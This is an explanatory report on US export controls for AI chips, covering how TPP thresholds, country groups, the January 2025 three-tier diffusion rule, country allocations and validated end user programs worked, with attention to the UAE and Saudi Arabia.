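# Country tiers in US AI chip export policy and the compute agreements with the Gulf states

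## How the United States controls exports of AI chips

The United States restricts which countries and companies may buy the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these restrictions as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which determine which goods need a license, and for which destinations, users and uses. BIS aimed its first AI chip controls at China in October 2022 and extended them to more than 40 countries a year later. In January 2025 it issued the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", or diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and capped what most of them could import. The government never enforced the rule and instead negotiated access country by country, above all with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. In November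 2026 BIS repealed most of the diffusion rule, restored the earlier country list and added five countries to it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### Why AI depends on specialized chips

The work of a large AI model is mostly matrix multiplication, in which the hardware multiplies two numbers, adds the result to a running total, and repeats this step trillions of times. Most of these steps do not depend on one another, so a chip that performs many thousands at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor that performs a few at a time. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) uses "chips" to mean semiconductors optimized for parallel computation. The leading kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed for drawing images. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA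 Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes GPUs as the state of the art for AI and supercomputing as well as for graphics.

A large model needs many such chips. Nvidia says its H100, a data center GPU released in 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. They would fill more than four H100s before any computing began. Developers therefore wire thousands of chips together in data centers. Serving a finished model to users takes the same kind of hardware, because every answer requires another pass through the parameters. A country's stock of chips limits both the models its companies can train and the number of people they can serve.

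The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave military reasons for the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It argued that models trained on advanced chips could improve weapons design, speed up battlefield decisions and support cyber attacks, and that China was seeking the chips for these purposes.

Most of these chips never pass through the United States. Nvidia designs the H100, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it. BIS claims authority over such chips through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, the EAR covers a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or of a plant that depends on them. Since nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools or design software, a chip shipped from Taiwan to Dubai can need a US license.

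### How a license decision works

A company that wanted to ship a server with eight H100s to a buyer in Abu Dhabi in early 2024 first had to classify it. Every controlled item has a code called an Export Control Classification Number. Advanced chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. Nine other entries have a ".z" paragraph for products that already had their own code, such as encryption equipment, but reach the same performance.

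A chip's place in 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which BIS defines as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The industry counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so the factor of 2 converts MacTOPS to the speed manufacturers print on their datasheets. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

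For the H100, Nvidia gives a speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, with an asterisk. The asterisk stands for "with sparsity", a shortcut that lets the chip skip some of the zeros in a matrix. Without it the values are half as high, as the University of Tübingen's *H100*, a technical page on the chip, confirms. BIS counts only the speed without the shortcut, so the calculation runs:

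1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5, and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

The H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so its score is the same: 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. BIS multiplies speed by bit length so that manufacturers gain nothing by quoting speeds for shorter numbers. The H100 scores only 4,288 on 64-bit numbers, but BIS uses the highest score. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that White House officials equated 26.9 million TPP with roughly 1,700 advanced chips, or about 15,824 TPP each, which supports the H100 figure.

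TPP doesn't account for memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as its predecessor, the H100, and about the same TPP, but it has more and faster memory. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, notes that this makes it better at running trained models. When BIS eased its policy on some sales to China in January 2026, it limited memory bandwidth as well as TPP, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules*.

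The exporter compares the chip's total processing performance (TPP) with the thresholds that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set in October 2023. Some of these thresholds also depend on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters.

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
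| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

BIS added a density threshold because buyers could otherwise have matched the computing power of restricted chips by combining a larger number of small ones. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lowering the TPP limit to 1,600 for every chip instead would have caught discontinued data center chips and gaming chips that the government did not want to control. 3A090 does not cover chips with a TPP below 4,800 if they are neither designed nor marketed for data centers. The H100 falls under 3A090.a, with a TPP 3.3 times the upper threshold and almost ten times the lower one.

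Next, the exporter looks up the destination. The EAR group countries by how favorably the United States treats them, and a country can belong to several groups. Groups A:5 and A:6 contain trusted partners, with the most trusted in A:5. Countries are in D:1 because of national security concerns, in D:4 because of concerns about missile technology, and in D:5 because they are under a US arms embargo. D:5 includes China, which includes Hong Kong for export control purposes. Under the October 2023 rules, an H100 needed a license for any destination in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6. In January 2025, Trade Compliance Resource Hub, a legal reference site, listed 47 such destinations, including the UAE. Germany, Poland, India and Malaysia were not among them, so a company could normally ship H100s there without a BIS license.

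Exporters must also consider who is buying. Since November 17, 2023, BIS has required a license for a shipment to any country if the exporter knows that the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore or Germany therefore counts as Chinese, however many holding companies are in between. Mondaq (2026), a publisher of legal commentary, advises exporters to trace a customer's ownership before they ship. BIS restated the requirement in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), amid confusion over whether the requirement still applied after the decision not to enforce the diffusion rule. The intended use matters too. For example, separate provisions cover military users and supercomputers in embargoed countries.

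Even when the destination or the buyer triggers a license requirement, a license exception may let the seller ship without applying if the shipment meets stated conditions. In 2023 BIS created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing for the weaker data center chips in 3A090.b and for consumer chips that score 4,800 or more. Before using it for a sale to China, a seller had to notify BIS and wait 25 days while the agencies reviewed the sale. Sales to the UAE required no notice. The exception did not cover military buyers in either country or data center chips in 3A090.a, such as the H100.

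The company with the server for Abu Dhabi therefore had to apply for a license, and its chances depended on which review policy applied. An application for an Emirati buyer carried a presumption of approval, meaning that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would generally approve it unless it found a reason not to. If the buyer was the Abu Dhabi subsidiary of a Chinese company, the application faced a presumption of denial, as it would have if the same server were going to Shanghai. Case-by-case review falls between these two policies and has no default. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips to case-by-case review for China and Macau.

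### How the controls reached the Gulf

The controls of October 2022 applied to China and Macau. Within a year, BIS had concluded that they were too easy to get around. It added the density thresholds because some chips just outside the original limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. It lengthened the country list because chips were reaching China through third countries. It added the parent-company rule because public reporting had identified Chinese companies that bought chips through foreign subsidiaries or ran data centers abroad, where a rule based on the shipment's destination did not apply to them. All three changes took effect in November 2023.

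BIS used existing country groups to choose the additional countries. It acknowledged that countries were in these groups because of concerns about national security, missile proliferation or arms embargoes, and said it was extending the chip controls to them because of the risk of diversion to China. The license requirement therefore covered all six Gulf monarchies (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE), as well as Moldova and Mongolia.

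The list was a rough guide to where chips might be diverted to China. BIS did not add Malaysia and Singapore until November 2026, when it cited diversion risks. The review policy drew finer distinctions than the list. BIS treated the Gulf states as possible channels to China rather than as adversaries, so their own companies got a presumption of approval that Chinese-owned companies in the same cities did not.

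The parent-company rule depended on who received the chips, so a Chinese company could still rent computing power from a data center that somebody else owned. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) knew of this problem in 2023 and asked cloud providers to comment on possible know-your-customer requirements. Three years later, it announced a license requirement aimed specifically at remote access in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

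Even with a presumption of approval, each sale to the Gulf states required an application and a wait, and the US government could attach whatever conditions it chose. In September 2024, it approved chips for a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE, under Microsoft's partnership with the Emirati company G42, but restricted who could access the chips and how they could be used, according to Chavez.

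BIS tried to simplify the procedure that autumn by extending its validated end user program to data centers. The program already covered other goods, and the Chinese subsidiary of the chip designer AMD had been an approved recipient. From October 2, 2024, data center operators in eligible countries could apply for the same status. According to *Export License Exception Expanded*, a notice from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, US exporters could ship designated items to an operator under one general authorization instead of many individual licenses if the operator first met strict physical security and cybersecurity standards.

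The program was voluntary and suited operators that expected to buy chips repeatedly and could afford to comply. BIS reworked it in the diffusion rule, published only fifteen weeks after the program opened. It seems to have made little difference in the Gulf. In October 2025, a year after the program opened, Chavez examined four large American partnerships in the UAE and Saudi Arabia and found no public report that any had obtained validated end user status.

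## How the January 2025 rule divided countries into three tiers

BIS released the diffusion rule on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and published it in the Federal Register two days later. The rule took effect the day it was released, but companies did not have to comply until May 15, 2025. BIS explained in the official notice, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), that companies needed time to study the new requirements and comment on them. Data center operators had until January 15, 2026 to meet some of the security standards.

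The policy had two declared aims. The first was to keep advanced AI away from adversaries, who might use it for weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks or mass surveillance. The second was to keep the development of the most advanced, or "frontier", models in the United States and a small circle of trusted partners. In the press release, BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier AI in the United States and closely allied countries, while still spreading American AI around the world. The fact sheet, the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), warned against offshoring the technology and called for a world in which AI "runs on American rails".

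These aims call for different controls. A well-guarded data center in Warsaw does little to help chips reach China, but it is a problem if the US also wants to keep the largest clusters of chips in a few countries, however honest the operator. The controls of 2022 and 2023 focused almost exclusively on keeping chips from China. With the diffusion rule, BIS began to regulate where friendly countries and companies could build data centers.

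### A license requirement for every country

Until January 2025, BIS required a license to send advanced chips to certain named countries and placed few restrictions on the rest. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required a license for every destination worldwide, then exempted certain countries, buyers and quantities. The tiers result from these exemptions and from the policies for reviewing license applications.

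The worldwide requirement applied to data center chips in 3A090.a, such as the H100, to computers containing them, and to related software and technology. The old country list still applied to weaker chips in 3A090.b. BIS also had to extend its authority over chips made abroad. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips now applied regardless of destination, so an H100 shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in Brazil needed a US license or an exemption.

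According to Covington, the exemptions covered transactions that BIS considered at low risk of diversion and those that would otherwise serve American security or foreign policy, including technological leadership. The second ground let BIS grant exemptions for reasons that had little to do with smuggling.

### The members of each tier

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden, Finland and Norway. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand.

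The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in group D:5, of which there were 23 in January 2025: Afghanistan, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, the Central African Republic, China, Cuba, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Haiti, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the official table of country groups, listed Nicaragua among the embargoed countries and did not list Cyprus anywhere in group D. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law firm summary, includes Cyprus and omits Nicaragua. Because the State Department decides which countries are under an arms embargo, the bottom tier could change without an amendment to the diffusion rule.

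Every other country was in the middle tier. BIS did not list these countries, a varied group that included Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel, Singapore, India, Brazil, Nigeria, Vietnam, Pakistan and all six Gulf monarchies. The license requirement was new for Poland and India. The UAE and Saudi Arabia had needed licenses since 2023, and for them the rule added a limit on how much BIS would approve.

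### Why these 18 partners?

BIS gave two reasons for its choice in the preamble to the rule, which Gibson Dunn quotes. The first was that the partner governments had "implemented measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technologies". The second was that their technology industries would encourage companies to use advanced AI in ways that served the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies.

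Neither reason explains which countries were in the top tier. Only 17 of the 37 countries in A:5, the most trusted group, were included. Poland was left out, although it belonged to all four of the international export control arrangements that BIS tracks in the same table. India, which the United States had added to A:5 in 2018, was also left out, although it belonged to three of the four. Taiwan was in the top tier even though it belonged to none of them and was only in the less trusted group A:6.

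Membership in A:5 is an imperfect test because the international arrangements cover conventional arms, missiles, nuclear goods, and chemical and biological weapons, and a country can follow them faithfully without restricting the resale of AI chips. Gibson Dunn's explanation is that the US government believed the middle-tier governments had not yet adopted the kind of controls on AI chips that the top tier had. This fits the Netherlands and Japan, which restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023 after negotiations with the United States.

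It fits Europe as a whole less well. Ten members of the European Union were in the top tier and 17 in the middle tier, although all 27 apply the same EU regulation on exports of dual-use goods (civilian goods with possible military uses). National authorities issue the licenses, so Germany may well enforce the regulation better than some other members. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study by the think tank CSIS, makes a similar point about allies in general. They often lack an equivalent of the foreign direct product rule or of the Entity List, the US list of foreign organizations subject to special license requirements. But they can generally impose some controls on advanced chips, and much depends on whether they are willing and able to enforce them. BIS may have had such differences in mind, but its rule only lists the chosen countries and gives no findings about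 any of them, so a government in the middle tier could not see where it had fallen short.

Military alliances do not explain the selection either. Of the 31 NATO members besides the United States, 12 were in the top tier and 19 in the middle tier. Ireland and New Zealand were in the top tier but are not NATO members.

The policy's second aim probably explains the list of 18 better than the stated criteria do. If officials wanted large AI clusters in only a few places, they had a reason to keep the list short, even if that left out countries that posed little risk of diversion. The rule also had no procedure for joining the list. A middle-tier government that gave the United States assurances about export controls and security could get a larger chip allocation, but it stayed in the middle tier.

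### What an exporter had to do

The table shows how BIS treated data center chips such as the H100. The first three rows apply when the buyer's headquarters and data center are in the same tier.

| | Top tier | Middle tier | Bottom tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales without an individual license | Any quantity | About 1,700 H100s per buyer a year | None |
| Review of license applications | Presumption of approval | Presumption of approval up to the country allocation, then a policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
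| Reason to apply for a license | Only if no exemption applied | Orders above the annual limit | Every order |
| Data center status open to companies based there | Universal or national | National | None |

A company shipping a server with eight H100s to a German buyer in Berlin could use a new license exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. It first had to give the buyer the server's classification code and obtain a signed certification, which the buyer needed to provide only once. With each shipment, it also had to state in writing that it was using the exception. If the buyer was going to receive more than 253 million TPP of computing power, or about 16,000 H100s, the exporter had to send the certification to BIS before the first shipment.

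The White House described this as "no restrictions". Quantities were unlimited, but the buyer had to certify that it would not pass the chips to anyone located or headquartered outside the top tier without permission from BIS, or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. A German company therefore needed BIS permission to resell the server to a customer in Warsaw, even though both countries are in the EU's single market.

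An exporter could ship small quantities of chips to a Polish company in Warsaw under the Low Processing Performance exception. The buyer had to certify that it had not used up its annual limit, and the exporter had to send BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days of shipping. Shipments of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s, required advance notice. BIS applied the limit to the ultimate parent company, so a group could not multiply its limit by ordering through several subsidiaries. The White House expected the overwhelming majority of orders to fall below the limit, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organizations.

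This exception could have helped small buyers in the Gulf, where even one H100 had previously required a license. The exception excluded only the bottom tier, but a separate provision blocked most license exceptions for these chips in D:1 and D:4 countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and BIS did not list the new exception among those still allowed there. The omission may have been an oversight, since the press release described the exception as available everywhere except in arms-embargoed countries.

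Larger orders from the middle tier needed a license. The applicant had to submit a purchase order and calculate the chips' total TPP, so BIS could count them against the country's allocation. BIS would generally approve applications until the allocation ran out and refuse them after that. A license was normally valid for one year instead of the usual four.

Companies planning to build large data centers could avoid individual licenses by becoming validated end users. BIS split this program, which it had opened in October 2024, into universal and national status. Universal status let a company based in the top tier build data centers anywhere outside the bottom tier under one authorization, but the company had to notify BIS 180 days before shipping chips to a new location. National status was open to companies based anywhere outside the bottom tier but covered only one country at a time. Both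 came with limits on computing power.

The security conditions banned windows in the server area and required either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion detection system with a response time of 15 minutes. The operator had to rid its supply chain of advanced chips from Chinese manufacturers and could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government or military. An accredited outside assessor had to certify compliance with the cybersecurity standards every year. Applicants for national status also had to name their current and potential customers and explain how they could prove that the chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the data center and secure servers nearby, since a long delay would indicate that the chips had moved.

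Unfinished chips often cross several borders before they are sold to a data center, so BIS made a separate exemption for chip manufacturing. Exporters could send chips without a license to private companies outside the bottom tier for development, production or storage. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) notes that these shipments did not count toward the country allocations, but exporters had to keep records of how many chips entered and left each facility.

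The rule changed little for buyers in China, which was in the bottom tier. BIS kept the presumption of denial for data center chips sent to that tier, regardless of quantity, and the notification procedure for weaker chips and consumer chips.

### Why headquarters mattered

To qualify for top-tier treatment, a shipment had to go to a top-tier country such as Germany, and both the buyer and its ultimate parent company had to be headquartered in the top tier. Under the 2023 parent-company rule, it had been enough that the parent was not Chinese. Now the Berlin subsidiary of an Indian or Emirati group could not use the top-tier exemption, and neither could a Polish company that moved its servers to Germany. The Berlin subsidiary of a Chinese group still faced a presumption of denial.

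Having its headquarters in the top tier also helped a company that wanted to put chips in the middle tier. A German company that wanted to put H100s in its own data center in Warsaw needed a license or another exemption because Poland was in the middle tier, but its application had a presumption of approval because the company was German. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explained that chips licensed to a company without validated end user status counted toward the host country's allocation. The regulatory text did not settle what would happen once Poland's allocation was full, since one provision favored approval for companies from the top tier and another called for denial.

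The test gave American and allied cloud companies an advantage in the middle tier. Microsoft could seek one universal authorization for data centers in the UAE, India and Brazil, while the Emirati company G42 would have needed a separate national authorization for each country, including its own. This served the aim of spreading American AI while keeping much of the hardware with companies that answered to the United States or a close partner. Gibson Dunn describes the rule as an attempt to use the lead of the United States and its close partners in computing power as leverage over AI development elsewhere.

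### The control on model weights

BIS also controlled model weights, the parameters of a trained model, because restricting chips would achieve less if an adversary could copy a finished model. The new classification, 4E091, covered closed-weight models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more computational operations. One H100 would need about 3,200 years to perform this many operations at its peak speed on 16-bit numbers. Sending such weights to any country required a license, and BIS would generally refuse one if the recipient or its parent was based outside the top tier. Companies based in the top tier could store their weights without a license anywhere outside the bottom tier if the facility met the security standards. An American developer could therefore run its model in a secure data center that it controlled in Abu Dhabi but could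 not normally give the weights to an Emirati company. Developers also did not need a license to share weights with permanent employees of top-tier companies, according to ArentFox Schiff's legal summary *The Parting Blow*. BIS exempted all open-weight models, as well as closed models less capable than the best open one, so the effective threshold would have risen as open models improved. King & Spalding knew of no open-weight model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations in January 2025. The control also applied to models trained abroad on chips subject to the EAR. Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce this, since foreign developers might not know that BIS claimed jurisdiction or might not accept it.

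## How much computing power each country and company could import

BIS set a separate limit for each way that data center chips could reach a middle-tier country. Small orders needed no license, while larger orders needed one that counted toward the country's allocation. Companies that BIS had approved in advance, called validated end users, had their own limits, and their chips did not count toward the allocation. A country could therefore import far more than its allocation through validated end users.

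BIS expressed these limits in total processing performance (TPP). Dividing a limit by the H100's score of 15,832 TPP gives the number of H100s. For the country allocation:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

Officials seem to have started from round numbers of chips when they set the limits. The White House gave the main limits as 1,700, 50,000, 100,000 and 320,000 advanced GPUs, and the lowest limit for national validated end users, 633 million TPP, equals exactly 40,000 chips at 15,825 TPP each.

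Only data center chips in 3A090.a, and products with equivalent performance, counted toward these limits. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) points out that Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China, did not count. Powerful gaming cards, which exporters could send to the middle tier under a separate exception, did not count either.

### Small orders

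Under the Low Processing Performance exception, BIS let each buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a license, equivalent to 1,699 H100s. Lennart Heim of the think tank RAND mentioned a price of about $30,000 per chip in *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a ChinaTalk podcast about the rule. At that price, a buyer could spend about $51 million a year under the exception. The limit covered purchases from all exporters together, and the buyer had to notify BIS on reaching it. The limit reset each January, so a company could buy about 5,100 H100s from 2025 through 2027.

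*NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, a notice from the US Census Bureau, describes such quantities as far below what is needed to train the most advanced models. That description fits a single year's purchases, since even at their theoretical peak speed on 16-bit numbers, 1,699 H100s would need almost two years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold for the control on model weights.

### The country allocation

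Each middle-tier country had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027 combined, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulatory text in a database of AI policy documents. If companies obtained licenses for the full amount in 2025, none would remain for the next two years. BIS planned annual reviews of allocations for later years with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, but announced no figures beyond 2027. India and Malta had the same allocation because the amount did not depend on population or the size of the economy.

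To see how much of a country's allocation remained, BIS added up the TPP of all chips it had licensed for that country since the start of 2025. Chips that had arrived earlier did not count. BIS described the allocation as a limit on the "installed base", meaning the chips in place at a given time, but the regulatory text had no procedure for subtracting chips that broke or that a licensee never bought. To discourage companies from reserving more than they needed, BIS generally limited each license to the quantity on the purchase order, but the order could be conditional on approval of the license, so an applicant did not have to commit money first.

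The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) calls 790 million TPP a "default" allocation, because a government could obtain more. BIS could raise a country's allocation by up to 100 percent, to a maximum of 1.58 billion TPP (about 99,800 H100s), if its government gave assurances to the United States. The White House said these arrangements would align the country's export controls, clean energy policy and technology security with those of the United States, but did not specify what a government had to do in each area. The official list of countries with higher allocations was empty when BIS published the rule.

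### National validated end users

A company with national status could own much more computing power, up to a ceiling that BIS set for each company in each country and raised in stages.

| Period | Ceiling in million TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
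| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 |

These limits are totals, so a company that already owned 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 could add only 20,000 in the following quarter. Unlike with the country allocation, BIS expressly did not count chips that had been lost, damaged, moved or resold toward a company's total.

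BIS did not limit how many companies in a country could have national status. Three such companies could together have owned about 960,000 H100s in 2027, 19 times the country allocation. The allocation in effect limited companies that BIS had not vetted. How much vetted companies could import depended largely on how many applications the US government approved. BIS's *Part 748*, the official text on applications, required a unanimous vote by a committee of the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy. The committee had 30 days to decide after receiving a complete application, not counting time spent waiting for more information from the applicant. A majority of the committee could withdraw the status.

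The applicant's government might also have to reach an agreement with Washington. BIS wrote in one provision that the United States "may" seek government assurances before granting national status, but in another it made an arrangement between the two governments a condition of eligibility. A company could lose its status if either government later withdrew from the arrangement, even if the company had followed every rule.

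### Universal validated end users

For universal status, which only top-tier companies could obtain, BIS set the limits as shares of the computing power a company owned worldwide, including the chips of parent companies and subsidiaries:

- at most 25 percent outside the top tier
- at most 7 percent in any one country outside the top tier
- for companies based in the United States, at most 50 percent outside the United States

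An American company with one million H100s had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could place up to 250,000 in the middle tier, with no more than 70,000 (7 percent) in any one country. If it placed 70,000 in each of three middle-tier countries, it could place only 40,000 in the rest of the tier.

BIS could impose extra requirements on a company seeking national status, depending on the risks of the location, but for universal status it ruled out any conditions beyond the published guidelines.

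### A data center with 100,000 chips

Until shortly before the rule, clusters of more than 20,000 chips had been rare, as Heim noted on ChinaTalk, but Elon Musk had just announced one with 100,000 H100s. Suppose that investors wanted to build a data center of that size in Brazil. It would need:

100,000 × 15,832 = 1,583,200,000 TPP

A Brazilian company limited to small orders of 1,699 H100s a year would need 59 years to fill the data center. With licenses, it could fill half the data center by using Brazil's entire allocation, but no other company in Brazil without validated status could then license chips until after 2027. If the allocation were doubled, the company would be 203 chips short and could buy those under the small-order exception, but again nothing would remain for anyone else to license.

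The company's best option was therefore national status. The ceiling for that status was 45 chips too low in the last quarter of 2025, so the company could not complete the data center until the first quarter of 2026. It would need approval from all four departments and probably an agreement between the Brazilian and US governments, but its imports would not use up any of Brazil's allocation.

An American cloud company with universal status would have to ask how large its worldwide stock of chips was. The Brazilian data center could make up at most 7 percent of the total:

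100,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 1.43 million H100s

The total of 1.43 million H100s, or chips of equivalent performance, includes the new data center, so the company would need about 1.33 million elsewhere. At least 714,000 of the total would have to be in the United States. The largest companies could probably reach such numbers. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* cites a projection that American AI developers and large cloud companies would deploy 14.3 million AI chips of various kinds in the United States by the end of 2025. An American company with only 200,000 H100s could install 14,000 in Brazil under universal status, but it could seek national status for Brazil instead.

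If the cloud company already had universal status and enough chips elsewhere, it would need no further approval for Brazil, only the 180 days' notice, and it would again use none of Brazil's allocation. Brazil would have the same computing power in both cases, but an American company would own it and decide whom to serve.

BIS wanted the owner of the chips to apply for validated status, so local investors, in Brazil for example, could build and own a data center and lease it to an American company that owned the chips. If another company operated the chips, the operator needed its own authorization.

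### Why the limits bought fewer chips each year

Newer chips have higher TPP scores, so each uses up more of a fixed limit. CSIS's conversions imply scores of 36,000 TPP for Nvidia's B200 and 60,000 for its successor, the GB300, which was due in late 2025. The table shows how many whole chips fit within each limit.

| Limit | H100 | B200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer and year | 1,699 | 747 | 448 |
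| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 49,898 | 21,944 | 13,166 |
| Doubled country allocation | 99,797 | 43,888 | 26,333 |
| National validated end user, end of 2025 | 99,955 | 43,958 | 26,375 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 319,858 | 140,666 | 84,400 |

If the Brazilian company with national status wanted 100,000 B200s instead of H100s, it would have to wait until the last quarter of 2026 to install them all. It could not install 100,000 GB300s before the end of 2027.

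CSIS extended the calculation by assuming that chip performance would keep doubling every 1.9 years, as the research group Epoch AI had found for earlier hardware. On that assumption, the country allocation would cover only about 6,400 chips of the kind available in 2027. CSIS warned that Nvidia's progress might be faster or slower.

13,166 GB300s provide about as much computing power, measured in TPP, as 49,898 H100s. But a middle-tier country's limit stayed the same while top-tier companies could buy as many of the new chips as they wanted, so the country would fall behind them. Buyers could offset this slightly by choosing H200s over H100s, because the H200's extra memory did not count toward the limits.

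BIS gave universal validated end users, the companies it trusted most, a limit that grew with the technology. If an American company replaced all its H100s with chips that were four times as powerful, its 7 percent share also became four times as large in TPP. National validated end users had ceilings that rose eightfold from the beginning of 2025 to 2027 and then stopped rising, and everyone else had fixed amounts.

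### The security duties of validated end users

BIS required validated data centers to have guards, yearly security assessments and a supply chain free of advanced Chinese chips. It also set detailed conditions for owning, operating and using the data centers, which applied to both national and universal status with a few differences.

A company could not have ties, including joint research, to military or intelligence bodies that the EAR restrict. It also had to show that neither China nor any other bottom-tier country owned, controlled or influenced it, and it could not rely on advanced Chinese networking equipment. According to CSIS, meeting this last condition could be expensive in middle-tier countries, since many had built cheap Chinese equipment into their networks.

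The data center had to meet security standards consistent with FedRAMP High, the level that the US government requires of cloud providers that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. Operators had to protect chips against tampering and seizure, plan secure shipments, and report any theft or loss in transit within 30 days. They also needed a program to detect employees who might steal technology or help others gain access. They had to dispose of worn-out chips through a procedure that BIS could verify.

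BIS was especially strict about closed-weight models above the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. An operator had to store the models' weights on devices that no other organization used and limit how much information could leave through each connection. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow interface for specific purposes, such as answering users' queries.

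Validated end users needed permission from BIS to train these models outside the top tier, or to rent out chips for companies based outside it to train them. They could run finished models for customers without it. They could also fine-tune a model, which means training it further for a particular purpose, if the fine-tuning took no more than 25 percent of the operations used for the original training. They were responsible for preventing uses that enabled human rights abuses, such as unlawful surveillance.

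Twice a year, each company had to report how many chips it had in each facility, and national validated end users also had to list their customers. BIS could inspect sites and records, and could revoke a company's status if it broke the rules.

### Who gained from the design

The large American cloud companies were best placed to use this system. They needed only one authorization for many countries, and, as RAND consultant Jimmy Goodrich pointed out on ChinaTalk, they already had large legal teams and FedRAMP certification. He expected well-funded companies such as the Emirati group G42 to apply for national status but doubted that a small cloud provider in Nepal would manage it.

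Delays could also bring the American companies new business. A developer in Malaysia might borrow billions of dollars for a data center and have to wait for national status, with loan payments due and no chips to rent out. CSIS expected such developers to lease their buildings to companies with universal status, which could install chips at once. Customers would then depend on American cloud services and find it expensive to switch to a provider such as China's Huawei.

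Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, call the result "effectively regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google". Regulatory capture usually means that companies have shaped a regulation to their own advantage. The three companies benefited from the rule, but that doesn't show they shaped it. ChinaTalk host Jordan Schneider says none of them supported it, even though it could have eliminated many of their competitors.

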